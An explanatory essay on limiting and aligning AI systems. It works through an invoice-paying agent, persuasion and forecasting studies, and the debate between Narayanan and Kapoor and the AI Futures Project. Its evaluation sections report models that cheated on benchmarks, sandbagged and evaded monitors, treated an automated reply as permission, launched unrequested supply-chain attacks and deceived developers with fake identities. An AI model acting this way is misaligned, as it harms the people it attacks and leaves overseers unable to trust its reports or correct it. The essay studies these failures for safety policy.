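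In every context, the organisation should also work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those that don't use AI. Stix and colleagues suggest threat modelling, which means mapping possible failures and attacks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

Next, the organisation reviews the system's affordances, meaning the tools and resources it can access. For each affordance, the organisation decides whether the task requires it and lists the actions it would make possible, including harmful ones. For example, an AI system that can create cloud accounts may be able to give itself more computing power. Listing the possible actions is manageable for a tool that looks up exchange rates, but nobody could complete the list for a web browser or a tool that runs any code. This is a good reason to withhold such tools from a system that can do without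 them.

Permissions then narrow what the system may do with the affordances that remain. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions the task requires, and weighing what each would add against the oversight it would remove. For example, a system that may run any code can act without its supervisor knowing. The organisation should repeat the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

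### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer receives 100 invoices a day, averaging $4,000 each. It wants an AI agent to match each invoice with an order and a delivery record, then pay it. A wrong payment costs money but seldom sets off other failures, so this is not a high-stakes context in Apollo's sense. It might become one if the agent worked for a hospital and a missed payment could interrupt oxygen deliveries.

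The agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery records, and to submit payments. It doesn't need a web browser, a tool for running code or an email account. The table shows what the company might gain and lose from withholding these tools and limiting the agent's permissions. All the figures are invented, including the clerk's wage of $30 an hour.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
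|---|---|---|
| No browser, code tool or email account | Sending company data to outsiders, or using these tools to gain more access | A clerk follows up eight unclear invoices a day, at ten minutes each: $40 |
| Payments only to approved suppliers, at the bank details on file | Paying invented companies or a fraudster's account | A clerk checks every new supplier and every change of bank details, and some suppliers have to wait |
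| Human approval above $10,000 | Large losses from a single mistake | A clerk checks five invoices a day, at ten minutes each: $25 |
| A total of $600,000 a day | Unlimited losses from many small payments | On busy days, some invoices wait until the next morning |
| A 24-hour delay before money leaves the bank | Losses from mistakes that someone notices within a day | The company misses some discounts for early payment |
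| A log that the agent can't edit | Hiding mistakes or fraud | Someone has to read the log |

The limits cover one another's gaps. An agent could avoid the $10,000 limit by splitting a $50,000 payment into six, but the daily limit would still cap the loss. The daily limit is high, but the agent could pay only approved suppliers, who would probably return most of the money.

Having the clerk check only unclear and large invoices costs $65 a day, compared with $500 for spending ten minutes on every invoice. Most of the saving comes from the first limits the company would choose. If it lowered the approval threshold from $10,000 to $1,000, the clerk might have to go back to checking most invoices, but the worst loss would hardly change because the cap on the daily total already limits it.

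These limits hold only if something other than the agent enforces them. For example, the company can have its bank reject payments over $10,000 instead of relying on the agent to obey an instruction not to make them. The company also has to consider unintended uses of the tools it grants. In the 2026 breaches, OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software as a message board.

The clerk may be the weakest part of the arrangement. An agent that can't add a supplier can still recommend one, and a clerk who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking them. If a fraudster hid instructions to the agent in an invoice, the agent's next recommendation could be false. The value of these limits therefore depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are.

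### Testing the predictions on persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agreed that chance limits what anyone can achieve in some fields, but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. People keep breaking records, and methods keep improving. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were at the limit of forecasting, but Philip Tetlock's research later identified "superforecasters" who did better.

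*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 7,000 participants, that compared how persuasive AI systems and people are. In three of them, each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

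| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

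Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

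In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or an effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new donation decision.

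These results don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against a person's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, noting that people often donate to charity voluntarily. They also meant their prediction to apply especially to teams of people with simple automated tools, but each conversation in the new experiments involved at most one human persuader.

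The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker, though. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trained people were already close to the limit in persuasion and that speed rarely mattered. In these conversations AI beat trained people by a clear margin, in large part because of its speed.

The tie at human speed also suggests a simple safeguard. The manufacturer could make its agent request approval through a short form with the documents attached, and give it no way to argue with the clerk. Nobody has tested this on clerks. They have more to lose than a paid volunteer rating a policy, but they may also deal with the same agent every day for years. If persuasion fades within months, repeated contact could matter more than any one conversation.

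The prediction about forecasting has held up better so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters by about 20%. It projects that the models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. The prediction is only that models won't gain a meaningful lead, so a tie wouldn't contradict it, but continued improvement after that would. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

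### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project also disputes the premise that organisations will wait for proof of reliability. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, and that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but its doctors can start using a chatbot right away. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points to the Grok chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in 2025. Grok was briefly taken offline, but millions of people kept relying on it after it returned.

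Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer in their essay, arguing that counting users exaggerates how much people depend on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that a few minutes of use can matter a great deal, citing reports, denied by the government, that AI had plausibly determined American tariff rates.

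Most of these examples involve advice. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan hasn't given it permission to prescribe anything, so widespread use of chatbots doesn't show that organisations are careless with permissions. But it exposes a gap in the argument for limiting power. If thousands of doctors follow the same model's advice, the model has considerable influence over medicine, even though no hospital decided to grant it. Limiting the model's permissions can't remove that influence, because the doctors act on the advice themselves.

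The objection is most serious for the three groups that the AI Futures Project considers most important: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own models for research with little regulation to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, partly because much of it is classified. Their account of cautious adoption may hold for hospitals and banks but not for the places where Apollo Research would most want limits.

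The importance of the boldest adopters also depends on who suffers when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless deployment to harm mainly the country that allowed it, which gives each government a reason to regulate. If a careless manufacturer loses money through its payment agent, other firms can learn from the loss. This reasoning fails if one careless organisation could release a system that nobody can stop, because other people's caution would not protect them.

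### Does control fail without alignment?

The AI Futures Project supports control while AI systems are still close to human ability. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system is part of the strategy that keeps humanity alive long enough to find better solutions. The project accepts that such controls might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable, but it objects to relying on them once AI systems far exceed human ability.

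The AI Futures Project uses a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens to illustrate the problem of defending against a hostile superintelligence. Mickens divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Governments that face such opponents practise counter-espionage as well as computer security, and a central task of counter-espionage is making sure their own agents aren't working for the enemy. The project compares this task to alignment, and would rather avoid creating a hostile superintelligence than try to defend against one with ordinary security.

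Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders would be in a better position than this, because people can inspect the inside of an AI system, use other AI systems to detect deception and put several layers of protection around it. They also deny that any system will outclass people assisted by AI the way Mossad outclasses an ordinary computer user.

The comparison with Mossad assumes part of what is in dispute. Mossad is dangerous because it has agents, money and a government behind it, as well as skill. A very capable AI system that starts without these has to acquire them, and limits on power are meant to prevent that. Intelligence agencies also restrict what each employee can see, since vetting sometimes fails. The comparison is therefore a better argument for combining alignment with access limits than for relying on alignment alone.

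The AI Futures Project is right, however, that evidence from ordinary security can't show how limits would perform against a system far more capable than its guards. The breaches of 2026 don't show this either, because OpenAI had left some of its standard safeguards off and the agents were much less capable than a superintelligence.

Stix and colleagues are closer to the AI Futures Project on the long-term prospects. They think it plausible that much more advanced systems could persuade or compel people to widen their access, or get round the limits in ways nobody can foresee. They also expect organisations to loosen the limits willingly, because each limit makes a system less useful and the benefits of wider access will grow. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, which is a claim about markets more than engineering.

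If access becomes that wide, Stix and colleagues want governments and developers to keep the danger in what they call "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans. This would be difficult to maintain because every new capability, tool or permission changes the risk, so a safeguard that was adequate last month may no longer be.

### Where the two camps agree

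In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three *AI 2027* authors to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

They all agreed that AI alignment was unsolved and that current AI systems would often remain misaligned in ways that tests missed. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also opposed letting current AI systems autonomously run critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making.

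This agreement makes limiting the power of today's AI systems a good policy on either view. Even the people most worried about superintelligence want such limits now, and Narayanan and Kapoor support investing in alignment research.

The remaining dispute is mostly about strong AGI, which the essay defines as AI systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both camps accept that AI would no longer be a normal technology if someone built and deployed such systems within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive in that time, with median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it could happen so soon, because they thought AI must learn from slow real-world experience to become that capable.

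They also disagree about what should happen to the limits if such systems arrive. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The team would consider giving AI systems important responsibilities only after rigorous proof that the systems were aligned or adequately controlled, and it sees limits mainly as a way to gain time for that work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of AI for the foreseeable future, with a growing share of human jobs devoted to controlling it.

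Narayanan (2026) later defended the normal-technology view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave in Seoul on 9 July, calling the framework correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs. His newsletter gives recursive self-improvement as an example of one, though he told the audience that he wasn't losing sleep over it. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August 2026 that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

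That argument concerns what agents can do now, which could change quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. They still wouldn't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't by itself remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. Those obstacles include the limits organisations place on access, so their forecast depends partly on organisations continuing to enforce those limits.

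## Aligning AI systems that hold power

Limits on access protect people only while organisations enforce them and AI systems can't get round them. Alignment is meant to protect people when those limits fail. Barring malfunctions and misuse, an aligned system should stay safe even if it holds a great deal of power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, want the main defences to be outside the model.

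### Why goals might matter most

The argument for alignment starts from the claim that AI capability will pass the human level. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to self-driving cars, which needed two decades of cautious road testing, as evidence that AI learns slowly in the real world. The project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows only how much data today's AI needs, and that amount could fall. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The project agrees there will be no sudden jump but thinks gradual growth can still be very steep.

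A recent test shows how steeply AI capability can rise in one field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended, so the result doesn't show that Astra could beat a capable security team. But anyone who had set limits based on Sol's failures would have had one model generation to revise them.

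The next assumption is that such systems will hold power, either because people give it to them or because they take it. Both happened on a small scale in the breaches of 2026.

On this view, goals are decisive because outside limits weaken as the gap between AI and people grows, while a system keeps its goals wherever it goes. For example, a bank's cap on payments works only on accounts at that bank, so a system that breaks into another bank escapes the cap but still has the same goals. Defenders also have to block every route to power, including those they haven't thought of, whereas a system that doesn't want more power won't look for one. AISI itself warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

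The growing gap is a problem for alignment too. People judge a model partly by whether its work looks right, and they will be worse judges of work they can't understand. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem of aligning AI that is smarter than people "scalable oversight". Alignment would be worth more as AI advances, but it would not necessarily be easier to achieve. A limit that sometimes fails could still remove more risk per dollar than research that never finds a working method.

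A system's goals may also change. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another. Research published by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Developers who align a model in isolation may therefore have to check it again when it works with other agents.

### How developers align a model

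A newly pretrained model continues text in whatever style it is given, helpful or not. To make it behave as intended, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers also use AI models as raters.

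This method rewards whatever raters approve of, which isn't always what developers want. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to tell users what they want to hear, a behavior called sycophancy.

Written principles make the standard more explicit. Developers can have an AI rater judge answers against the principles, or teach the model to consult them while it reasons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to write out their reasoning in a long chain of thought before they answer, and that this helps them follow the company's policies. For Astra, OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and how it grades answers during reinforcement learning.

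Developers check the results mainly by observing how models behave. They use fixed sets of test questions, simulated jobs that offer a chance to misbehave, and automated audits in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misconduct. They also read the models' chains of thought for signs of bad intentions.

Clean results in such tests can't rule out rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3 ÷ *r*. So 300 clean runs give reasonable confidence only that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model that performed a million tasks a day could misbehave 10,000 times a day. To get the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

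### Training against deception

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a way to train models directly against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Researchers can't observe a model's goals directly, so the team measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini principles against such actions and trained the models to reason about those principles before acting.

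The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

Some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing that they were being tested. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The rate of covert actions could therefore be higher than 0.4% in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

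### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research has been slow partly because it needs skilled people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that resembles people supervising superhuman AI. The agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the idea to ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method counted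 only if it left the model's general abilities roughly intact.

The agents' score was the share of the safety gap they closed:

safety gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model's score rose from 40% to 85%, the method would have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one of them doesn't improve. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. Using the geometric mean made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

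Anthropic reported that by August 2026 the agents had found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so using varied tests seems important.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But these averages understate the human work, because the agents' best method on deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers also couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents'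 result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck.

The agents' low cost may matter more than whether they beat the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so five agents cost about $130, not counting the computing power for training. So if a failure has good benchmarks, a little added effort may now reduce it substantially.

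Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its normal alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

These successes all depended on someone having already identified the failure and built a way to measure it. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often use to make models more capable.

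The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitor flagged attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The company warns that future models may not reveal them.

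### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra a few weeks later and reported a change of this kind. On many measures Astra was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI had both models perform simulated coding work based on its own internal tasks and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. The flagged cases included bypassing access controls and removing the need for human approval. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

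But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. They still affect how far its good results can be trusted. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and its monitor catches 80 cases. If the next model misbehaves as often but reveals less in its reasoning, the monitor might catch only 40, halving the number of flags with no improvement in behaviour. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's lower count, and monitors can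 also use a model's actions to detect misbehaviour. But ruling it out would require knowing what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches for each model.

Tests are also less informative when the model recognises them. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

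OpenAI distinguishes what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from oversight gaming, the more serious case in which the model acts on that reasoning and so undermines the test's validity. OpenAI measures metagaming only when it appears in the written chain of thought. If models become more selective about what they write there, the measure could fall while the behaviour continues. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

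### Unrequested attacks in simulation

AISI's own tests of Astra gave a less favourable result. The institute studied how often OpenAI's models launch attacks nobody asked for during a security exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed one against software outside the scope of the exercise.

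| Model | Runs with a completed, unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |

The tests took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so these figures don't estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. AISI considers the models' awareness of the simulation the main limitation. A model that suspects its targets are fake may attack them more freely than it would real ones, or it may behave better because it thinks someone is watching.

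Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. A well-aligned agent should ask first, but asking offers little protection if the agent treats almost any reply as approval.

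Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the table doesn't show how much more willing Astra was. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one completes three-quarters of its attempts and the other a sixth, they will score 30% and about 7%, close to the figures for Astra and Sol. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill may not fully explain the gap. A more capable model with the same tendencies does more damage, so whether the cause is skill or willingness hardly matters to a potential victim.

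Real events make it hard to dismiss the result as an effect of the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the work. The contrast with the more worrying results of the cyber tests suggests that a model's alignment can differ greatly between kinds of task, so a single overall score could hide the dangerous cases.

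### Can a model judge harm without context?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model can't tell a marketing email from a phishing one also applies to whole campaigns. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that an attacker can request each step separately, from searching public profiles to choosing targets, so only the attacker's software contains the whole plan. They conclude that models' refusals will always be brittle, and that building a model that can't be misused is as impossible as building a computer that can't be misused.

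Recent models are harder to turn against their users. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for placing the main defences against misuse outside the model therefore still looks sound.

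The argument is much weaker for misalignment, where no outside attacker is hiding the plan from the model. In AISI's simulation, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It had made the plan itself, so it had the context that a criminal would have withheld. Training can in principle teach a model not to carry out plans like that.

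Models could still behave in misaligned ways because they lack context. Agents in a large group may each see only a small part of what the group is doing, and a model may wrongly believe that real targets are simulated. Developers could address the second problem by training models to treat every target as real unless they have good evidence that it isn't, though this would make some legitimate security testing harder.

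### Is catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how the future will unfold and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

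The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of either event at 0% or 100%, and forecasters who don't know it have to use judgement in both cases. They disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus running from 16% to 40% for a nuclear war before 2050. The project accepts that AI is the harder case, but thinks the difference is only one of degree.

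The project also objects that waiting for proof can be disastrous. In early March 2020, some commentators expected COVID-19 to become a global catastrophe because cases were growing exponentially. Others thought this prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as the assumption that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The project concedes that plenty of other scares came to nothing, including the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and argues only that people should not treat great uncertainty as evidence of safety.

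The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify giving the risk less weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The overall probability is 2%, and someone who had to decide today should take it as seriously as any other 2% risk. But research is more valuable here than it would be if the 2% were well established, because a good study might show that expensive precautions are unnecessary, or that they are urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly make reducing uncertainty a policy goal, and they support alignment research. The project overstates their position when it reads them as telling policymakers to ignore the risk.

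The asteroid comparison is less apt for how research would settle the question. Astronomers could measure YR4's path years before any impact, and observing the asteroid did not change its path. AI systems may behave differently when observed, and the ones that could cause a catastrophe may not exist yet. The attacks in AISI's tests show that the risk of serious unrequested harm is above zero, but they don't show whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

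### Is deception an engineering problem?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They point out that testing for it is already standard and that progress in AI also improves detection. The evidence partly supports them. Apollo Research and OpenAI sharply reduced covert actions with ordinary training, Anthropic's agents reduced deception in small models with little downside, and OpenAI looked for and found Astra's ability to evade monitors.

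Most engineers work with materials that don't respond to inspection. A steel beam has the same strength whether or not anyone is testing it. Computer security is a closer comparison to AI alignment because attackers adapt, and security engineers repair flaws as attackers find them. That works when each new flaw does limited damage. People who fear superintelligence expect the first serious failure to be irreversible, which would make it too late for repairs.

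Repair also depends on finding the right flaws. AISI designed its test of Astra partly around earlier incidents and thinks others can extend the method. But it describes spotting unprecedented failures as an "urgent and open technical question". Even if developers train away every failure that testers describe, a model could still have a faulty tendency that shows up in a new form.

Engineers can therefore make progress on deception. How reassuring this is depends on whether they can detect the remaining deception before a system has enough power to do irreversible harm. Limiting a system's power helps because it gives engineers more chances to learn from survivable failures.

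### Does alignment improve as fast as capability?

The comparison between Sol and Astra is mixed. Astra always took over AISI's protected network, which Sol never did. It was seriously flagged about half as often as Sol in ordinary coding work, but completed unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation more than four times as often. OpenAI later shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Capability kept improving, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the same network in a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

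A falling rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to show that alignment is keeping up, because AI systems are also doing more work and becoming better at whatever they attempt. A rough measure of the danger would be:

expected harm = number of tasks × share with a harmful attempt × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success

In an invented example, a new model makes harmful attempts half as often per task as the old one. People give it three times as many tasks, and its attempts succeed twice as often. Even if each success does only as much damage as before, expected harm triples. To keep expected harm constant, developers would have had to cut the rate of attempts per task to a sixth of its old level.

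Nobody has published a series that tracks all of these factors across several generations of models. Testers who wanted to produce one would need to:

- run old and new models on the same tasks, while keeping some tasks secret so that developers can't train on them;
- count attempts separately from successes;
- report results with and without the safeguards that protect the released product;
- estimate how much each model's behaviour changes when it believes it is in a test;
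- plant known cases of misbehaviour, to find out what share the monitors catch;
- test long tasks and groups of agents as well as single short conversations.

The planted cases may be the most useful addition at present, because without them a drop in flags could mean either better behaviour or weaker monitoring. But they wouldn't cover misbehaviour nobody has thought to plant.

AI could help alignment keep pace with capabilities by doing much of the research. Agents can test hundreds of methods in the time a person needs to test a few, and they need not get worse at this as models improve. But AI companies can use the same agents to make models more capable, and capability is often easier to measure than alignment. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. If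 that is right, alignment is now limited more by a shortage of trustworthy tests than by a shortage of training methods, and an extra dollar probably reduces risk more if researchers spend it on tests that a model can't recognise or game.

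## Market incentives to keep AI under control

Testing, monitoring and access limits cost money, so a company's spending on them depends partly on how much it loses when its AI goes wrong. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They want regulation to reinforce this pressure and cover cases where it is insufficient.

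The prediction is probably right for many everyday failures. If an AI agent keeps paying the wrong suppliers, the company using it will see from its accounts that money is missing, know which product to blame and stop buying it. The seller has a good reason to fix the agent. But this works only if the buyer notices the failure, can trace it to the product and can penalize the seller, at least by taking its business elsewhere.

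Customers often can't penalize a supplier for an AI failure because they don't notice the failure, can't tell which supplier caused it, or aren't the people harmed. An employer never meets the good candidates whom a hiring tool rejected. A firm that uses AI from five suppliers may not know which one leaked its data. An agent may also harm people who never chose to use it, and who therefore can't respond by switching to a competitor.

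### Who pays for an accident

Suppose a developer could postpone a release to do more testing. The delay would cost it $60 million in wages and lost sales, but would halve the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, from 2% to 1%. Expected damage would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Society would gain more than the delay costs, so the developer ought to wait.

Whether it does wait depends on how much of the damage it would bear itself, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If it cares only about money, it waits when:

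share of damage it bears × fall in expected damage > cost of delay

| Share of damage the developer bears | What it saves by waiting | What waiting costs it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30 million | $60 million | Ships now |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million | Indifferent |
| 80% | $80 million | $60 million | Waits |

The developer that bears 30% may fully understand the risk. Shipping now makes it $30 million better off and everyone else $70 million worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality.

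Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning to explain why companies in many industries once competed by neglecting safety. Their examples include American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was, workers couldn't easily judge how safe a workplace was, and companies left others to bear the cost of accidents. Companies stopped competing to cut corners once regulation made them bear that cost.

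### Self-driving cars and social media

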